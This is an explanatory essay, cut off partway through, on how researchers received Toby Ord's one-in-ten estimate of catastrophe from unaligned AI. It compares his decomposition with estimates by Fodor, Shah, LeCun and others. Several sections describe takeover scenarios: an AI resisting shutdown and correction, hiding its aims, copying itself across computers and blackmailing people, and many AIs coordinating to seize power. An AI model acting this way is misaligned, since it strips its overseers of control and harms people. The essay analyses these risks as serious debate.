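# How machine learning researchers received Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI

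## What Ord estimated and how he reached the number

In March 2020 Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford University, published *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, a book about how humanity might destroy itself or lose its future. It includes a table of his estimates of how likely each kind of catastrophe was over the next hundred years. He put the total risk at about one in six. The largest entry, by a wide margin, was "unaligned artificial intelligence", at about one in ten. Machine learning researchers have since recalculated, dismissed and defended numbers like his, mostly without naming him.

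Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes human extinction, but also a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover and a dystopia from which they never escape, both of which leave survivors. Unaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its makers, or humanity, want it to have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that outperforms humans at almost every task. Ord's figures are credences, or subjective probabilities, which express how strongly he believes something given what he knows. They are not frequencies, since there is no record of past civilisations that built AGI.

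The book's title is Ord's name for the period since the invention of nuclear weapons, in which, as he explained in Oxford Alumni's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*, the risks humanity poses to itself far exceed the natural ones. His table shows the same imbalance. These are its main entries, leaving out asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards that add almost nothing to the total:

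| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making (nanotechnology, dystopian scenarios and so on) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
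| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

The risks other than AI in Ord's table add up to about 9%, so AI accounts for slightly more than half of the danger he sees. Anyone who rejects his one-in-ten estimate for AI therefore also rejects most of his one-in-six estimate for all risks combined.

### Fifty per cent times twenty per cent

Ord gave the plainest account of the number in a podcast interview in the week the book came out, which Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, published for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that Ord advises. He split the question in two. What is the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years? And if they do, what is the chance that humanity loses its whole potential as a result? He answered about 50% to the first and about 20% to the second (he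 phrased it as an 80% chance of getting through the transition still in charge of our future). In symbols:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI this century) × P(losing control, given AGI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

He offered this as a way to look at his 10%. It is unclear from the interview whether he first reached the number this way or split up a number he already had. Either way, the split is useful because it shows which parts of the estimate a critic would have to dispute. The table below is illustrative, and only the 10% in it is Ord's.

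| Chance of AGI this century | If the chance of losing control is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 25% |
| 75% | 3.75% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Disagreement about control can raise Ord's estimate more than disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century. Someone who is certain that it will arrive, but otherwise agrees with Ord, would only double his estimate, while a different view about control could multiply it by almost five or reduce it to nearly zero.

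### Where the 50% came from

Ord relied on other people's views to estimate the chance of AGI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the typical AI expert puts it at about 50% this century, that surveys of the public give about the same figure, and that this was consistent with his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science). He thought anyone with a wildly different number would have to explain why.

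*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the expert survey that Ord describes in his book. In May and June 2016, the team contacted the researchers who had published the year before at NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged forecast gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. Ord prints these dates as 2025 and 2061, counting from 2016.

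So he copied the dates correctly, but the survey doesn't clearly support "50% this century". If the chance is 50% by 2061, it must be higher by 2120, when Ord's hundred years run out, so the answer to this question supports a larger number than his. Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group the logically similar question of when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That group's 50% date was 122 years away, in 2138, after Ord's century ends. His 50% is between what the two answers imply, which looks like a reasonable compromise, although a change of wording that moves the answer by 77 years suggests that respondents didn't have firm views.

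The forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those who had done their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had done it in North America expected it in 74. The answers shifted, too, depending on whether the question fixed the year and asked for a probability or the reverse. A third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive. Ord warned his readers about some of this. He took the survey as a measure of what experts find plausible and pointed out how much they disagreed.

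### Where the 20% came from

The chance of losing control is Ord's own judgement, and the argument behind it takes up most of his pages on AI.

Ord began by arguing that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and blackbirds because of human mental abilities, among which he counted communicating and working in teams. If researchers built an AI system that surpassed people in almost every domain, people would lose the advantage that put them in charge. They might still keep control by building systems that always obey, or systems whose goals match human goals so closely that obedience doesn't matter. Ord claimed that nobody yet knew how to do either.

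Ord explains why using reinforcement learning, the technique that looked most promising when he was writing. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to get more reward, and a reward function determines which acts or outcomes earn it. Designers can write this function by hand for an Atari score, but human values are too complicated for that. The agent can also infer the function from watching people, which works for flying a drone but doesn't yet come close to capturing everything a person cares about. People also disagree with one another and change their minds. The agent would therefore end up with a flawed copy of human values. That may be mostly harmless if the agent is weak, but Ord argues that a very capable agent would have further goals that follow from the flawed one. Since it collects no reward once switched off, it has a reason to prevent that, to stop people from correcting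 its reward function, to acquire money and computers, and to hide all of this until nobody can stop it.

Ord sketches one way software could take over, which he means as a minimum of what is possible. The system copies itself to thousands of insecure computers, hijacks millions more, steals money through them, and pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things. He calls the last step, from something like a large criminal underworld to decisive power over the world, more speculative.

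In the interview, Arden Koehler raised the obvious objection that if the danger is so clear, people surely won't build the AI. Ord answered that the danger will never be quite clear. He said that estimates will vary, and that those who happen to have the lowest estimates will go ahead, under commercial and military pressure. He added that nuclear weapons were plainly dangerous too, and that some planners counted the danger as an advantage.

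All of this supports the claim that the chance of losing control is substantial, but it doesn't favor 20% over 5% or 60%. When Wiblin and colleagues asked about the number, Ord said that people working on alignment (giving AI systems the right goals) find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful, so it is hard to claim much more than an 80% chance of success. He also said that a reasonable starting point is between 5% and 95%, and that he saw no reason to start near zero and demand proof. Multiplying that range by a 50% chance of AGI gives 2.5% to 47.5%.

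The appeal to alignment researchers is probably weaker than it sounds, because people who choose that work tend to have thought the problem serious before they began. Grace and colleagues put a similar question to machine learning researchers in general, and the answers were much more evenly split. 33% thought the problem harder than other problems in the field, 26% thought it easier, and 42% thought it about as hard.

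### What the surveyed researchers thought of the danger

Ord also used the same survey to show that worry about AI was not a fringe position. Half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Seventy per cent agreed with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, on his broad argument about why advanced AI might be a risk. And 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, while 12% wanted it to have less.

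All three figures match what Grace and colleagues reported, though two of them need some unpacking.

The 5% is a median, so it is correct that half of respondents gave at least 5%. The question asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, supposing that it exists, so the answer is comparable to Ord's 20% risk given AGI rather than his overall 10%. Multiplying the 5% by his 50% chance that AGI arrives gives 2.5%. The comparison is rough, because "extremely bad" is vaguer than "existential catastrophe" and could include disasters that have nothing to do with unaligned goals. The typical respondent's estimate of the risk after AGI arrives was about a quarter of Ord's. The same people gave median chances of 20% to an "extremely good" outcome and 25% to a good one. The survey is decent support for Ord's 50%. On his 20%, it is evidence that many researchers took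 the danger seriously but that most thought it smaller than he did.

Ord's 70% combines three answers to a survey question about Russell's argument. In outline, Russell argues that a very capable machine with a goal that omits part of what people value will pursue that goal at the expense of whatever was left out. Respondents read an excerpt and then said whether it pointed at an important problem. Thirty-one per cent called the problem moderately important, 34% important, and 5% among the most important in the field, so nearly half of the 70% chose the weakest of the three ratings. In the next question, 63% said that working on this problem *now* was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

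Ord leaves that last result out of his discussion of the survey, but it is less damaging to him than it might look. He argues in the book that the two sides mostly agree that AGI is possible and could be dangerous, but disagree about whether a threat that seems decades away deserves attention today. If he is right, one would expect roughly this result, with a majority who think the problem is real but can wait.

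### How much precision he claimed

In the caption to his table, Ord says to treat each estimate as the right order of magnitude, since it could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. For unaligned AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Michael Aird (2020) found even this surprisingly confident. He thought that for some of these risks, one could still be unsure of the order of magnitude after a decade of work. He also pointed out that the error can't be symmetrical when an estimate is already high, because the true risk could be a hundred times smaller than 10% but not a hundred times greater. A commenter suggested that the factor of 3 might just reflect rounding. If Ord rounds to the nearest power of ten, he can be off by at most a factor of the square root of ten, which is about 3.2.

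Ord allowed more room for error in conversation than in his caption. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% was "just not all that different" from his own number, because with so little evidence it doesn't take much to move someone by a factor of five, and the right actions would be much the same in either case. In the book he goes further, saying that even a sceptic at one in a hundred is not so far from him. He also described the 10% as an average over a broad range of possible values. Someone split evenly between 1% and 19% would report 10%, as would someone sure of 10%, but the two would react quite differently to new evidence. Ord said that the big numbers for uncertain risks were the ones that could change the most.

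The caveat readers most often miss is that Ord's 10% covers more than extinction. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he said in the 2020 interview. He thought it unclear that even an AI that went badly wrong would want to kill everyone, since humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. But people who survived only because such a system let them would have lost their future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. His credence in AI killing everyone must then be below 10%, though he has not said how far below. The confusion goes back at least to the web page for that interview, which lists among its topics Ord's estimate of unaligned AI "causing human extinction".

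### Two things the number leaves unclear

The label "unaligned AI" does not settle which disasters Ord was counting. Aird listed five candidates:

- AI systems that don't even try to do what their operators want, including ones that scheme to seize power;
- systems that do try, and make a catastrophic mistake;
- systems that serve their operators faithfully, where the operators are malicious or hungry for power;
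- systems that follow the values people believe they hold, when those are not what people would value on reflection;
- systems with no goals of their own that make the world more dangerous as a side effect, for instance by unsettling the balance between nuclear powers.

Ord writes mostly about the scheming scenario, which he says he focused on because he found it the most plausible. He also mentions a slow slide of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of AI, but Aird couldn't tell whether the one in ten includes them. If it doesn't, Ord's table has no row for them, and the whole risk from AI is larger than 10%. The product of 50% and 20% doesn't help much to settle this, because "losing our whole potential" after AGI arrives could describe nearly all of these threats. The uncertainty matters when comparing estimates. A researcher who gives 10% for *all* harm from AI may be less worried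 than Ord about misaligned systems in particular, even though the two numbers are the same.

The other uncertainty is whether the figure assumes that people try to prevent the disaster. Ord says in the book that it does. His estimates already allow for humanity waking up to the risks and making substantial efforts to reduce them, and would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects us to remove before pulling the trigger. This implies a total risk of something like two in six under business as usual, but he gives no such figure for AI alone. A reader who sees only the number could easily take it to mean the risk if nobody does anything. A researcher who says "10% if we do nothing special" is more optimistic than Ord, though nobody can work out exactly by how much.

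### What Ord has said since

Ord returned to his estimates in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He said people would be wondering about his new numbers, but gave none. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far". He called the picture on AI mixed.

One change was in the technology his argument relied on. The leading systems of 2019 were game-playing agents, trained by reinforcement learning to beat an opponent, and they had no information about human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models. These are not agents by default, so the scenario he had concentrated on no longer applied directly, though he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. He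 thought the difficulty had shifted from giving a machine enough information about ethics to making it care about ethics. But he feared that the race between the largest technology companies would push the labs into riskier releases. Government interest had grown much faster than he expected, which he considered good news.

In an interview recorded in May 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," he said. He thought the world had been lucky that the easiest route to capable AI turned out to involve imitating people, but he was very concerned that companies would cut corners to win.

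Ord's most recent statement comes from July 2026, when he told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median date for "transformative AI" was 2038. He uses that term for systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He said he couldn't rule out its arriving within nine months, and he argued for a moratorium on building superintelligence. The published summary of the conversation contains no new figure for the risk, and Ord appears never to have replaced his 10% estimate.

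The new date still affects Ord's original calculation. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity would arrive within a hundred years. He now gives a 50% chance to something about as demanding within twelve years, so his estimate for the whole century must be well above 50%. If it were 85%, as an illustration, and the chance of losing control were still 20%, the product would be 17%. That is within the margin he allowed in 2020, so he can keep "one in ten" without contradiction. But if he still means exactly 10%, he must now put humanity's chance of keeping control above the 80% he gave in 2020, and he has not said that he does.

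## Researchers who disputed the inputs

Someone can accept Ord's method, which multiplies the chance of AGI by the chance of losing control of it, and still reach a figure far from one in ten by disagreeing about the facts. The fullest exchange of this kind about Ord's own estimate took place in 2020, in the comments under an online essay. The best-known rejection of the scenario behind the estimate came in 2023, from two researchers who were debating AI risk in general.

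### Few direct reactions

No machine learning researcher appears to have reviewed *The Precipice*. Its reviewers were mostly philosophers, such as Robert Sparrow ("Defending the Far Future", *Australian Book Review*, 2020) and Martin Sand (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), along with some risk analysts and bloggers.

Two 2022 papers on AI risk cite the estimate as background, without disputing it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* includes it in a summary of earlier work, when introducing unaligned AI as one of the largest sources of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists it among existing forecasts, but changes the period from Ord's next hundred years to the 21st century, which ends twenty years sooner.

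Interviews seem a better place to look for spontaneous reactions. In early 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked 97 AI researchers what they thought of the long-term risks. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains eleven of the conversations. Ord does not appear in the answers that Gates summarised. Gates certainly knew Ord's book, since *The Precipice* is on the reading list for Gates's talk about the project at Stanford's *HAI Weekly Seminar*.

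One interviewee who agreed to be named, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, knew the AI safety literature unusually well. When he described his worries in Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he mentioned the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, but not Ord. He used an argument very like Ord's, though. He said that primates produced something slightly smarter than themselves and slightly unaligned, and now nothing a monkey does affects the future of monkeys. He also wondered why people in AI safety talked so little about runaway governments, which he thought could bring about a permanent dystopia with or without AI.

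Most of the researchers had probably not read Ord, so their silence about him isn't evidence that they agreed or disagreed. Gates noted that most interviewees from the two conferences hadn't heard of AI alignment or thought much about the world fifty or more years ahead.

### Fodor's four steps

The most detailed direct answer came from James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*. Fodor writes about AI researchers as an outsider, and his essay matters here mainly because two people who worked on AI replied to it. He thought Ord had greatly overestimated both of his largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics. For AI, he listed four things that would all have to happen:

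1. Researchers develop AGI within the next century (50%).
2. The AI gains enough power to take over from humanity (10%).
3. It has a reason to take over (10%).
4. It either kills everyone or keeps control permanently, in a way that greatly reduces humanity's potential (10%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Multiplying them gives:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

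That is 1 in 2,000, or 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. Fodor gives AGI the same 50% chance as Ord, so the entire difference comes from the chance of disaster if AGI arrives, which Ord puts at 20% and Fodor at 0.1%. The shared 50% is slightly surprising, because Fodor spends a good part of the essay arguing that AGI is further off than Ord suggests, because deep learning generalises badly, needs enormous datasets and makes absurd mistakes when someone tampers with its inputs.

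On the second step, Fodor argued that intelligence doesn't decide who rules. As far as anyone can tell, human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously because people learned to cooperate on a larger scale and build on the work of earlier generations. Ord had cited Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained control of a large share of the world. Fodor answered that none of the three was among the greatest minds of his generation, and that they mostly took over existing armies and governments, using skills like oratory and political scheming. He thought a machine without a body would struggle to inspire the same loyalty and fear.

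He pointed out that Ord's argument about motive describes an agent that maximises reward, whereas people often settle for good enough or act out of habit. He also expected researchers to simulate a whole human brain before they built AGI any other way, and thought society could socialise such a mind much as it socialises children. Language models have since made the brain-simulation forecast look poor. Finally, he argued that a bad regime need not last forever, because a superintelligent ruler's values would keep changing.

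Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and that he gave them mostly to show how far he was from Ord. He judged each of the last three steps "unlikely" and took that to mean 10%. If "unlikely" meant 20%, the total would be 0.4%, and at 30% it would be about 1.4%, 27 times his answer. The essay is better evidence that someone could reasonably doubt each of Ord's steps than that the risk is 1 in 2,000.

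### Shah's 1% and Shah's 8%

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of work in the field, replied under the essay. He was glad that Fodor had written out his reasoning but disagreed "pretty strongly" with the part on AI.

Shah did accept one objection, that Ord's argument about motive relies too heavily on reinforcement learning. He preferred the version in Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell starts by observing that almost every AI system so far optimises for a fixed specification of what to achieve. On his argument, a superintelligent agent with any fixed specification would seek power in the way Ord described, so researchers need to change how they build AI. Shah added that the argument doesn't establish a probability of catastrophe, because researchers might make the change anyway.

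The other objections did not persuade Shah. He wrote that, whatever mental property does let an agent dominate the world, there is a non-trivial chance that future AI will be superhuman at it. He saw no reason an AI couldn't deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing with each other in 2020. He gave a less than 1% chance that an AI that had subjugated humanity would later change its motives and stop. He also bet that within five years AI would work well in areas with no clear measure of success, which Fodor had treated as a serious obstacle. In March 2023, about two and a half years later, Shah noted that systems like ChatGPT had done so.

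He then put his own numbers on Fodor's four steps:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012

This is about 1%, or 24 times Fodor's figure. The largest part of the difference comes from the last step, where Shah has 99% and Fodor has 10%. Shah was less worried than Fodor about power, because he expected an ecosystem of AI systems with no single one strong enough to overpower everyone else. His 30% for motive looks high for an optimist because it assumes that one system has already got that far ahead. In that case, it probably took people by surprise, and they are less likely to have solved alignment.

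But Shah said this wasn't the route he would have chosen. He replaced the second and third steps with a single one, in which a large fraction of the world's AI systems have a reason to seize power and are able to do it by coordinating. He gave about 10% to their having the motive and about 95% to their being able to act on it, and rounded the product to 10%:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.08

So his final answer was 8% (without the rounding it would be 7.5%). The table sets the three calculations beside Ord's.

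| | Ord | Fodor | Shah, one dominant AI | Shah, many AIs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within the century | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is able to take over | – | 10% | 5% | about 95% |
| AI has a reason to take over | – | 10% | 30% | about 10% |
| The result is permanent | – | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| All steps after AGI combined | 20% | 0.1% | 1.5% | about 10% |
| Total | 10% | 0.05% | 1.2% | about 8% |

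Switching from one AI to many multiplies Shah's estimate by almost seven. No single input on which he and Fodor differed matters as much, except Fodor's 10% for permanence. Shah chose 5% because he expected AI systems to be evenly matched, not because he expected them to be weak. That balance protects people only as long as the systems don't act together. If they do, the chance that they are able to take over rises to 95%, and the only remaining protection is that most of them don't want to.

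A low number in a chain like this can therefore come from the choice of scenario. Shah's first calculation differs from Ord's estimate by a factor of eight, but his preferred one is well within the factor of 3 that Ord allowed for his own estimate. Shah did, however, assume a higher chance of AGI than Ord and half Ord's chance of losing control.

Rohin Shah had already given a similar figure in an interview with the research group AI Impacts. In his newsletter summary of the conversation, he put the chance that AI would *not* cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by longtermists, who give priority to the very long-term future. He expected problems to show up early and the machine learning community to fix them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI. This estimate assumed that AI would improve gradually. If it improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance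 of doom at 70%, with much less confidence.

That answer leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, which matches Ord's number, but Shah was more optimistic than Ord. Ord assumed that humanity would make serious efforts to reduce the risk, while Shah left out any additional effort by the people most worried about it. Shah said elsewhere that his estimate covered only AI systems working against humans, and that at another time of day he might have put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

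The same newsletter summarises an interview with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who reasoned a little like Fodor. He thought the argument for doom could fail at many points, and that a failure at any one of them would avert disaster. He still estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. A long list of things that would have to go wrong therefore doesn't by itself lead to a tiny estimate, because the estimate depends on how likely each one is once the others have happened.

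### Ngo's objection to perfect optimisers

Richard Ngo joined the thread under Fodor's essay and broadly took Shah's side. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Daniel Filan (2022) introduced him in March 2022 as a former DeepMind research engineer then working on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Ngo gave no probability in the thread, but he disputed the argument Shah had borrowed from Russell.

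Shah claimed that using a perfect optimiser to pursue a fixed objective in the real world would almost certainly lead to an existential catastrophe. He wanted a better reason to feel safe than that today's optimisers are imperfect. Ngo agreed that perfect optimisers would be dangerous, but said that nobody was going to train anything "within light-years of perfect optimisation". He compared the argument to opposing larger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole and destroy the Earth, which may be true but isn't why bombs are dangerous.

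Shah replied that he would say the same about systems that were merely much better than humans. He added that if he knew bombs turned into black holes at some unknown size, he *would* count that as a reason to stop building bigger ones.

Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. It is already far better than any human at producing networks that do well at a task. Ngo argued that even if it were many times better, using it to train a network on CIFAR (a standard collection of small labelled pictures) still wouldn't produce a malicious superintelligence, because nothing in the task pushes the network towards knowing about the world. The network would memorise the pictures long before that. Ngo said real trouble would also require a lot of information about the world, and perhaps a lot of interaction with it, and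 he thought this requirement was the serious part of the argument.

This seems right to me as a point about CIFAR, but it isn't reassuring about systems that learn from a large part of what humans have written and then act in the world. Ngo himself feared "inner misalignment", in which a system learns goals that differ from the ones its training was meant to reward. He thought this was the danger that might actually kill people, and he worried that a weak argument for a real danger would put experts off.

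He illustrated this by imagining how a top machine learning researcher would have explained, in about 2015, why they didn't believe the case for AI risk. The researcher would have called the theorems about utility functions trivial. They would have found the story of the AI that turns everything into paperclips dumb, because engineers reward systems for doing things people like and would never offer unlimited reward for unlimited paperclips. They would have added that if hand-written objectives went wrong, engineers could train systems on examples labelled by humans instead.

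Ngo thought these would have been *correct* replies to the public arguments of the time. He had come to give mainstream researchers the benefit of the doubt, since it was natural for them to assume that we train things and, if they don't do what we want, we train them better. Ngo invented the speech, so it isn't a record of what such researchers said, but it shows that someone who took the danger seriously could also think his colleagues had been reasonable to dismiss it.

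### LeCun's case against the second factor

Shah had told Ngo that he had talked to many people in AI and never seen anyone argue that getting machines to intend the right thing would be easy. At most, they said "maybe". In 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, was much more confident that it would be easy.

The resolution at a public debate in Toronto on 22 June was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute opposed it, and Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, defended it. The resolution included no probability or deadline, and it wasn't about Ord's estimate. But LeCun had a view on each of Ord's two factors. He thought that human-level AI was coming, and that the chance of losing control of it was close to zero.

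LeCun told the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, in an interview for The Hub shortly before they went on stage that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He said nobody can yet explain how to do it because nobody has invented the machine, and that asking for safety now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He also said that human-level AI won't suddenly emerge and that people will have to build it on purpose, starting with systems much less intelligent than themselves, which they can run in a sandbox and turn off.

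Ord had argued that a capable agent would seek power as a means to almost any goal. LeCun saw the desire to dominate as a product of evolution in social species. He said that baboons and chimpanzees have it but orangutans don't. He argued that it doesn't come with intelligence even in people, since the smartest are generally not the ones who want to lead. He concluded that engineers would build subservient machines with no wish to rule. This doesn't quite answer Ord's argument, in which an AI would seek power only as a means and needs no desire to dominate. Bengio made the same point as Ord to Griffiths, saying that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal.

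LeCun also argued that if criminals got hold of powerful AI, the good people would outnumber them and have more funding and more powerful AI. He thought people would stop if nobody could make the technology safe, as engineers did in the 1950s when they seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets and then dropped them as too dangerous. Ord had expected the least worried developers to go ahead anyway.

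Many of LeCun's colleagues shared his trust in ordinary engineering. Gates had asked researchers about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 40 never did. Common objections were that normal AI development would solve the problem along the way and that testing would catch failures before release. One person sorted most of the answers, rather loosely, so the exact split is not very reliable.

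Karl von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* that LeCun compared the existential risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased towards Tegmark's side. His summary also originally said that Bengio put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to explain that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI. If the chance of AGI is 50%, as Ord estimated, the chance of losing control would have to be 1 in 50 million for the overall risk to be 1 in 100 million.

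### Mitchell's case

Mitchell agreed with LeCun about the resolution but about little else. Her main objection was to Ord's first factor, or at least to the idea that anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. She told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like in 500 years, but that current systems had no agency and no desires. In her view they were tools, which people mistook for minds because people can't help projecting intentions onto anything that talks. She thought language models missed a great deal of what people learn by acting on the world from infancy, because the models learn passively from text and nobody writes much of that knowledge down.

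Mitchell gave an example of how stories become exaggerated as they are retold. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, hired a human worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots. She looked into it and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even use the web. A person had prompted it at each stage, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

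She also disputed the second factor. She found only deliberate misuse plausible among the proposed scenarios, and she doubted that even misuse could destroy humanity. She argued that complex societies are resilient as well as fragile, and that an attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias, and perhaps to disrupt economies, but she did not consider these existential threats. She thought that treating them as existential could itself do harm by distorting how people think about AI and depriving them of some of its benefits.

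### How sure can a sceptic be?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to both of them a few days later in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes* (2023). His estimate is further from theirs than Ord's is, as he puts the chance that AI causes human *extinction* within fifty years at more than 10%. But his reply to Mitchell doesn't depend on that number. He argued that no one should claim "more than 30 years away" about AI with 99% confidence, since deep learning had been obscure thirty years earlier. Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but other researchers were already working on causal reasoning, intuitive physics and embodied learning, which critics say language models lack. He was equally opposed to 99% confidence that such AI was *less* than 30 years away.

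Thirty years is also short compared with the century that Ord's estimate covers. Someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive in the foreseeable future, and takes that to mean thirty years, has not addressed the last seventy. Byrnes remarked that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

Byrnes compared LeCun to someone who says that fires don't spread through cities. An outside observer can say that, because there are fire codes and a fire department, but the fire chief shouldn't. Ord's estimate already allows for serious efforts to prevent a catastrophe, so to disagree with him, LeCun has to believe that those efforts will almost certainly succeed, not just that people will make them.

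That belief rested on a particular design. LeCun told Griffiths that he had come up with a potential way to make AI safe, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Byrnes had studied the proposal and thought it would produce AI that pursued its own interests with callous disregard for people. If Byrnes is right, the plan to defeat bad AI with good AI also fails, because there would be no powerful good AI to do it.

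Even without settling that technical question, we can see how much confidence the sceptical position requires. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the design will work, and 90% sure that everybody would hold off if it didn't. Those figures are generous for an untested machine and an unprecedented act of restraint, but they still leave a 1% chance of losing control. With even odds of AGI, the total is 0.5%. That is a twentieth of Ord's estimate, so LeCun could fairly call Ord's number far too high, but it is also 500,000 times the asteroid figure. Arguments like his can justify a number well below Ord's, but justifying one that is practically zero would take much stronger evidence.

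### What has changed since 2023

Mitchell was right about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, but the example is now weak evidence about what AI can do. Language models now browse the web, write and run programs, and carry out long tasks without a person typing in each step. Von Wendt summarised her view as being that AI will be subhuman for a long time, which has become hard to maintain. Her point about the resilience of society holds up better, since it was not a claim about how capable AI would become. The ability to carry out long tasks also does not prove that a system has desires of its own, although Ord's argument needs only that it pursues goals.

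In June 2023, LeCun told Griffiths that autoregressive language models, which write by predicting one word after another, would disappear within five years and be replaced by more controllable systems able to reason and plan. As of December 2026, the leading systems are still language models, and developers have taught them to do a good deal of reasoning and planning.

LeCun also told Griffiths that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected them to reach human-level intelligence by scaling up should expect the result to be unsafe too. He wasn't worried, because he was confident that they would never reach that level. By his own reasoning, then, every advance in language models weakens his case for putting Ord's second factor near zero.

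## The charge that no evidence supports such a number

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe well enough for a government to act on the estimate. Fodor, Shah and LeCun all thought they could say something about that likelihood, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Fodor's 1 in 2,000 is no better founded than Ord's 1 in 10.

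Their July 2024 essay does not name Ord. Its example is "10% over a few decades", which they say would obviously be high enough to make AI a top priority for society. Ord's 10% covers a whole century and includes disasters that leave survivors, whereas they write about extinction. But they object to where such numbers come from, and that objection applies equally to his.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a government must explain its restrictions to the people it governs. If it stops a company from releasing an AI model because of a probability, the forecaster has to be able to say how they got it. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, since anyone can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability: count similar cases in the past, calculate from a theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.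 They think all three fail for AI.

### Counting past cases

Insurers estimate how likely a driver is to crash by looking at what happened to a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, since drivers can be grouped by city, age or car. For car crashes, though, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

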